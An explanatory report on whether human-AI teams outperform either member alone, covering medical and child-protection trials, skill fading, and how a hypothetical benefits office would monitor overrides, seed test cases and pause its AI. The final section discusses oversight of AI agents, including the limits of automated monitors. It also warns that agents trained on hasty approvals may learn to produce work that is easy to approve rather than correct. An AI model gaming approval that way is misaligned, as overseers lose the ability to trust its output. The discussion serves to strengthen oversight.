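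This way of scoring may favour the AI because it rewards accurate probability estimates, while a dermatologist normally has to decide whether to remove a mole. Campagner and colleagues instead counted right and wrong diagnoses, and found teams that beat both members in three of seven clinical datasets. These readings were also not part of any patient's care. Still, similar results appear outside medicine. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same face. People with AI advice were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of these studies.

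Khosravi and Huo contrast the clinical results with *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a coding benchmark in which people and machines working together clearly outperformed either working alone. Forty-five computer science students and recent graduates each did two programming tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They solved 17 of 90 tasks (18.89%) alone and 28 of 90 (31.11%) with the assistant. The coding agent alone solved 3 of 450 (0.67%).

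The agent did so badly largely because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that agents failed. They hid requirements in diagrams, vague descriptions and old code. They kept a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of the trial versions and no other leading model solved more than 10%. They also included tedious work that would slow down an unaided programmer. The benchmark therefore shows that a team can succeed on tasks selected to need both members, but not how common such tasks are.

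The AI could hardly ever finish a task by itself, but about half of the participants said they had switched to a fundamentally different approach that it proposed. This is some evidence that it contributed ideas as well as typing. The benefit was greatest on the hardest tasks, where people solved 2 of 30 alone and 7 of 30 with its help.

The agents dated from July 2025. Luo and colleagues expect newer ones to solve some of these tasks without a person, and agents have improved so much since then that the team may no longer perform best.

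### Breast screening

The largest trials with real patients are in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score. The score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI procedure reduced radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

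The main test was whether more cancers would appear between screening rounds, since many of these are cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 cancers between rounds per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. They had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so AI-supported screening met this criterion.

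The news site ecancer reported that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, but the trial did not establish a fall, because a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.41). There is stronger evidence that screening became more sensitive. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers that came to light during screening or in the following two years, compared with 73.8% without AI, and false alarms were equally common in both groups.

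Screening can become more sensitive without preventing many later cancers. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, a difference of 76. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds, 82 compared with 93. Some of the other 65 extra detections would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. It is therefore uncertain how much the extra detections help patients, though AI support clearly saved radiologists time.

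MASAI compared a team with people alone, and had no group in which the AI decided by itself. Another trial went further towards automation by putting the scans of 31,301 women through both ordinary double reading and an AI strategy in which no radiologist looked at the scans that the AI rated low risk. The radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower under the AI strategy. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the two strategies together found 252 cancers. The AI strategy found 228, including 54 that ordinary reading missed, and ordinary reading found 198, including 24 that the AI strategy missed.

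Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 were in scans that the AI had rated low risk. Radiologists missed the other 13 even with the AI's help. A hospital that rejected the strategy would have missed the 54, but one that adopted it would have to be able to explain to the 11 women why no radiologist had looked at their scans.

AI can also direct scarce resources without giving a diagnosis. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, in which an AI identified women who had normal mammograms but a high predicted risk of cancer. "Early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who then had an MRI. This is evidence that MRI helps the women the AI selects, but it does not show that the AI selects them better than a simpler rule would.

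CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that a larger, £10 million trial has begun in England and is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Despite its size, the trial will not settle whether radiologists should stay involved unless it compares radiologists working with AI to the AI alone.

### The child-protection trial

The best evidence from a public agency comes from a Colorado county, where Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five child-protection workers. The teams meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They have only minutes for most decisions and investigate about 30% of reports.

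The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams could see risk scores only for randomly chosen households, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted a child's chance of entering foster care within two years, from below 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. The model relied mostly on the family's earlier contact with child protection and had no information about the new allegation.

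A team first heard the allegation read aloud. Someone, usually the supervisor, then looked up the score, and the workers talked until they all agreed on what to do. They didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes for at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

#### Injuries and investigations

Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records. There were 166 injury admissions per 1,000 children without the score and about 34 fewer with it, a fall of 21%. This result is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. An index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds before the trial, but not this way of combining them. A simple count of the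 same visits gives a weaker result (p = 0.100).

The evidence of a benefit is therefore good but not conclusive. A temporary fault prevented the team from seeing the scores of 11% of the children for whom they should have been available. These children's outcomes resembled those of the control group, which supports the view that seeing the scores helped.

The teams achieved this while investigating families at the same overall rate. Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, but teams chose different children within each level of risk. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also later had fewer harmful incidents, although this result is less certain.

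Grimon and Mills think the score helped workers who did not follow it by saving them from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time for what had changed. The meeting notes give some support to this. When the score was available, workers were slightly more likely to mention siblings and custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior". Almost all of the improvement came from complicated reports, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

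#### Differences between groups

In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children had worse outcomes than other children, and girls had worse outcomes than boys. With the score, the estimated gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to their misuse of a statistical command. There is some reason to hope that the score narrowed these gaps and little sign that it widened them, but the trial included too few Black children to say much about race.

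The change in which children teams investigated is more striking. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills detected no rise in harm among low-scoring Black children, but could easily have missed one.

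#### The comparison that nobody ran

The law did not allow the county to let the score alone decide which children to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the county had investigated the top 30%. Where workers had made the same choice as this rule, the outcome was already known. Where workers had investigated a child but the rule would not have, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation, which favours the AI. For children whom only the rule would have investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

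Under realistic assumptions, the team did better than this generous estimate of the AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and algorithm together outperformed either alone. A randomised trial supports the comparison with people, but the comparison with the AI rests only on an estimate for a model that could not read the new allegation. A model that could read it might have done better by itself, but nobody tested one.

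### What the successful teams had in common

Relative skill has the most evidence. Teams tend to outperform both members when the person is more skilled than the model, as with the birds and probably in the child-protection trial. But an office that keeps buying better models can't count on the person staying ahead for long. Once the model is better, the person has to contribute something other than general skill.

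Having information that the machine lacks may help people make better decisions with it, but is evidently not enough on its own. The child-protection workers had heard the allegation, and the radiologists did relatively better when they knew the patient's history. The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial could also learn things in court that the risk assessment left out, but the judge's decisions were not measurably better with the assessment than without it.

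The child-protection workers, by contrast, knew exactly what the score left out. They had practised on examples such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which they must investigate whatever the score. The agency had kept the tool narrow partly to remind workers that their own judgement mattered. The most useful lesson for the benefits office, whose screen does not mention the letter, may be to tell staff what a score leaves out.

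Another difference is that the workers discuss their decisions, so one who wants to disregard the score, or to follow it blindly, has to convince four colleagues. On some measures, the equity gains were larger in larger teams, but team size was not randomly assigned, and Grimon and Mills could not tell whether larger teams also prevented more harm. It is therefore still unclear whether discussion matters. An office could test this by randomly assigning some disputed files to one caseworker and others to two who must agree.

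Whether a trial finds a benefit also depends on what researchers measure. If Grimon and Mills had measured foster-care placements or repeat reports, they would have found no clear effect. If they had looked only at how often teams investigated high-scoring children, they would have concluded that workers were ignoring the tool. MASAI's results look much more impressive when measured by cancers found than by cancers that appeared later. The safest choice is an outcome close to the harm the decision is meant to prevent, recorded by someone who had no part in the decision.

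### Whether to remove the person

Where the AI alone does better than the team, keeping the person means more mistakes. In the hotel-review experiment, the team made four more per 100 reviews. The same increase in cancer diagnosis would be hard to defend merely because patients like to have a doctor involved. Vaccaro and colleagues say that, judged only by the performance researchers measured, using one member of the team alone would have been better on average.

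That condition matters a great deal, because the measure may leave out what the person adds. In the benefits office, the team is right and the AI wrong on 70 files. Suppose that 30 of these depend on a letter the AI never received, and that the evaluators work out the "right" answers from the same database fields the AI uses. They would mark the team wrong and the AI right on those 30 files. The team would then appear to get 830 files right instead of 860, and the AI 880 instead of 850, so the office might wrongly conclude that the AI does better alone and dismiss its caseworkers.

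An accurate prediction of risk is also not always enough to decide whether an agency should investigate. In the Colorado county, a family with a long history may get a high score, but the law does not permit an investigation unless the new report describes abuse or neglect. A high score indicates that a child is at risk, but not whether another visit would help. Within the previous year, the county had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score. Sending investigators strictly by score could take them to many families for whom they can do little more.

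These are good reasons to keep a person only if that person supplies what the AI lacks. The hiring and lending professionals in the European experiment instead applied their own preferences about gender and nationality. A caseworker who approves each label in ten seconds doesn't read the letter. An office that wants to keep people for information or fairness should therefore say what it expects them to add and check that they do. For example, it could count how many overrides cite a document the AI didn't have, and how many of those a careful review upholds.

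An office can remove people from some decisions and keep them in others. The second screening trial, for example, took radiologists off only the low-risk scans. That is easier to justify than automating benefit refusals, because most of what a radiologist needs is in the image that the AI also examines, and many missed cancers eventually come to light. An office cannot assume that a claim file contains most of what a caseworker needs, or that many wrongful refusals will be discovered later.

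## Checking the team after deployment

A trial shows how a team performs with the cases, software and staff it has at the time, which can all change later. If a nearby factory closes, the benefits office may get hundreds of applications in which the most important document is a letter the AI never receives. The supplier may release a version of the model that is more accurate overall but makes mistakes caseworkers have not learned to expect. Caseworkers may also check the AI's advice less carefully as they get used to it or as their workload rises, and they may lose skills they no longer practise.

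A test can go out of date even when people get better at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the accuracy of people who checked facts without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% with experience. The best form of AI assistance then no longer made a significant difference.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran a trial to test whether doctors notice when an AI gets worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

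With this advice, the physicians were right 81.45% of the time in the first block and 58.33% in the last. From the second block onwards they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians did before seeing its advice. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so they rejected 58% of them. Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) did so when asked directly about changes.

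Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the last block they were right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Based on the published standard deviations, chance could produce a gap this size in a single block (p ≈ 0.09), so answering first may not do harm, but it evidently gave no protection here. The physicians' unaided answers did not get significantly worse during the trial, but their confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more readily than they doubted the AI.

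The trial took place in a laboratory, without patients, and the AI deteriorated much faster than most real systems would. In the last block, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, which makes the result harder to explain. The number of students probably matters less, because experience made no difference in this trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience offered only partial protection. When a supposed AI gave wrong advice, very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

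Arithmetic helps explain why so few people noticed. A physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on an average of 2.6 out of ten recordings, and with a 60% accurate one on 4.4. One person can easily miss that difference, but a hospital would detect it by pooling thousands of cases, provided it records first answers. Schlicker and colleagues likewise want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

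### Whether skills fade

The best-known evidence of skill loss is a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it for some patients. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it.

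The AI may not have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. In their letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the task when an AI reliably handles one part. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

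Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors also showed no significant loss. However, the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, found no decline in colonoscopies without AI, but ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

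Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided work by doctors who were still using it for other patients. The effect may therefore be temporary. That would not help an office much when its system fails, because its caseworkers would have been using the system the day before.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, explain why an organisation might knowingly let skills fade. In their model, a better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration, an organisation with a very good checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With a poorer checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements.

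Some industries require a minimum amount of practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings within the previous 90 days. A benefits office could have every caseworker decide some files unaided each month.

### Oversight as a job

Checking an AI can also be tedious. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching, each tutor had to review at least five conversations between students and an AI learning assistant each week. The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. But the task was repetitive, they couldn't see whether their comments changed anything, and they didn't know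 what standard to apply. One tutor noticed that they had judged the same issue in opposite ways in different conversations.

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the software, and tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to review and share interesting ones with each other. The researchers used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions only once, and tutors still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set a standard, because an interface can't make up for a missing one. The study was small and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it does not establish that dull work makes people miss more errors.

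Still, the benefits office can easily avoid both problems. It can tell caseworkers which of their overrides a careful review upheld, and it can set written rules for disputed questions, such as whether caring for a parent is a good reason to leave a job.

### What the office should monitor

Suppose the office now receives 1,000 applications a month and gets the same results as in its original test. The AI Act requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems, and the office's case records already contain much of the data needed for this.

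| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Override rate, by caseworker and applicant group** | A change in how people respond to the advice | Whether the model has improved or people are checking less |
| **Time per case, with and without letters** | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether a long time means careful reading or a coffee break |
| **Seeded cases with known answers** | How many planted mistakes caseworkers catch | Whether they catch kinds of mistake that nobody planted |
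| **Random files decided without advice** | Caseworkers' current unaided accuracy | Whether a fall comes from weaker skills or harder files |
| **Outcomes: careful review of a random sample, plus appeals** | How often final decisions are wrong, and for whom | Why they are wrong, or what is happening this week |
| **Retest after each model change** | Whether the new version makes different mistakes and the team still does better | How caseworkers will behave after months with it |

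An individual caseworker's override rate varies a lot by chance. The office's overall rate is 13%. A caseworker with that underlying rate who handles 100 files a month will override the AI seven or fewer times in about 4% of months. With ten such caseworkers, at least one will do so in more than a third of months, so a manager should look at several months of data before drawing conclusions about anyone. Differences in override rates between applicant groups are also ambiguous, because the AI may be more accurate for one group.

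Seeded cases are altered copies of closed files that the office mixes into the queue, while software blocks any letter or payment they would trigger. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the consultant Neely (2026) recommends using them to test whether human oversight works. The cases should include both correct and incorrect advice, because otherwise a caseworker who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Caseworkers should know that seeded cases exist but not which ones they are.

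To measure how accurately caseworkers decide without help, the software hides its advice on 50 randomly chosen files a month. If a caseworker's decision differs from the hidden advice, a second caseworker settles the case before a letter goes out, so these applicants don't get a worse service. After a year, the office would have 600 unaided decisions and could estimate their accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If accuracy has fallen, the office can give caseworkers old files of known difficulty to find out whether their skills or the cases have changed.

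The office should also carefully review 100 ordinary decisions a month. It can track the team's errors with a cumulative sum, the method the Japanese colonoscopy study used to track detection. The team is normally wrong 14% of the time, so the office adds 0.86 for each wrong decision and subtracts 0.14 for each right one. The total stays near zero while the error rate is 14%, but rises by about 6 for every 100 reviews if the rate reaches 20%. A steady climb is easier to see than a change in noisy monthly percentages.

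*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends tracking review times, overrides and whether reviewers catch planted errors, but warns that this is workplace surveillance and that measures lose their value once they become targets. A caseworker with an override target can meet it by overriding at random. The office should therefore use these measures to investigate the system and working conditions, not to review caseworkers' performance.

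### A falling override rate

A year after launch, the override rate has fallen from 13% to 8%. The supplier has released a new version of the model, and the manager assumes that caseworkers disagree with it less because its advice is better.

But at launch, caseworkers also overruled 7% of the AI's correct recommendations. If they still behaved the same way, the override rate would fall to 8% only if the new model were wrong in about 2% of cases. The office investigates and finds that the AI is still wrong in 15% of cases. It also compares the results for seeded cases, 100 with wrong advice and 100 with correct advice each time.

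| | At launch | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 13% | 8% |
| Wrong advice caught | 47 of 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Right advice overruled | 7 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Right decisions per 1,000 real files | 860 | 860 |

The fall from 47 to 29 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so caseworkers are almost certainly checking less. The team's accuracy has not changed, because for every 1,000 files, caseworkers now miss 26 more of the AI's mistakes but wrongly overrule it 26 fewer times.

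But the office now has less protection if the AI gets worse. With an AI that was only 70% accurate, the team would now be right 76% of the time, whereas at launch it would have been right 79% of the time. The cause may be that caseworkers have stopped reading the letters in the files. Time records show that files with letters used to take longer than the others and no longer do. If the manager has raised the daily quota, lowering it would be a better first step than more training on automation bias.

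### When to pause the system

Pausing the system also leads to mistakes, since caseworkers alone make 60 more per 1,000 files than the team does when the system works normally. The office should therefore pause it when the advice no longer helps. If caseworkers respond to advice as they did at launch, the team does no better than caseworkers alone once the AI's accuracy falls to about 72%, so pausing at 75% leaves some margin.

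| Finding | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| An obvious fault, such as another applicant's income on the screen | Stop using the advice immediately | Any caseworker for their own files, the duty manager for the whole office |
| Caseworkers catch fewer than 35 of 100 seeded mistakes | Investigate within a week and reduce caseloads | The head of casework |
| The AI is right on fewer than 80% of the last 300 reviewed files | Investigate, and have a second caseworker read every refusal | The head of casework |
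| The AI is right on fewer than 75% of them, or the team does no better than unaided caseworkers | Pause the system | The duty manager, without asking the supplier |
| The gap in wrong refusals between groups exceeds 15 percentage points | Have a second caseworker read every refusal and look for the cause | The head of casework |

These thresholds suit the invented office, and a real office would have to calculate its own. An office should not pause only the "refuse" recommendations, because caseworkers would soon learn that a blank screen means "refuse". During a full pause, the software should keep computing recommendations without showing them, so the office can tell when they have improved. The head of the office should decide when to restart, based on written evidence from someone whose targets do not depend on the system. The office also needs enough practised caseworkers to do the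 work without the system, or nobody will dare to pause it.

### When agents do most of the work

An agent can collect the income records, read the documents, apply the rules and draft the letter, leaving the caseworker to approve a finished decision. Programmers already work this way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period.

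Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because they learned that it deserved more trust, because they gave in to a growing backlog, or out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit because comments became rarer as approvals rose. But better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, and nobody measured whether the code had improved. Deliberately inserting errors to see whether reviewers caught them could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

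For an agent, the office should seed mistakes in the intermediate steps, such as using the March payslip when the file contains a later one. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't catch that. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checking financial briefs caught a third of the planted errors when it could look up one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not involve people, but they also can't catch mistakes in documents they have no time to open.

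At AI companies, agents already produce far more than people can read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Reviewers who see only flagged work can't learn what the monitor misses, so an office that relies on automated monitors should also have people read a random sample of unflagged cases.

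Pausing an agent may also come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that stop switches and rollbacks may not work when actions are fast or irreversible. A benefits agent should therefore need approval before it sends a refusal or stops a payment, even if it can collect records without it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent design erodes the skills that oversight requires. Agents repeatedly ask for approval and produce long records faster than people can read them, so users stop paying attention. Users also get less practice at the underlying task. If developers then train agents on these hasty approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

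One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the damage to people's skills lasts. The Norwegian trial gives some reason to think skills can survive a period with AI. The argument is stronger for attention, which can fail during hours of approving actions even if people's skills are intact.

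Others expect better explanations and activity logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that a tired person may not read them and that only an employer can provide breaks, rotate staff and schedule unaided practice. They also recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's, although doing so did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

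The most ambitious objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that user approval is a poor guide to alignment because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. An office can't settle that dispute, but it can have caseworkers decide a random sample of claims from the original documents, then compare their decisions with the agent's. This gives the caseworkers some practice, and if they review the claims carefully and mostly agree with the agent, the office has evidence for giving it more freedom on that type of claim.
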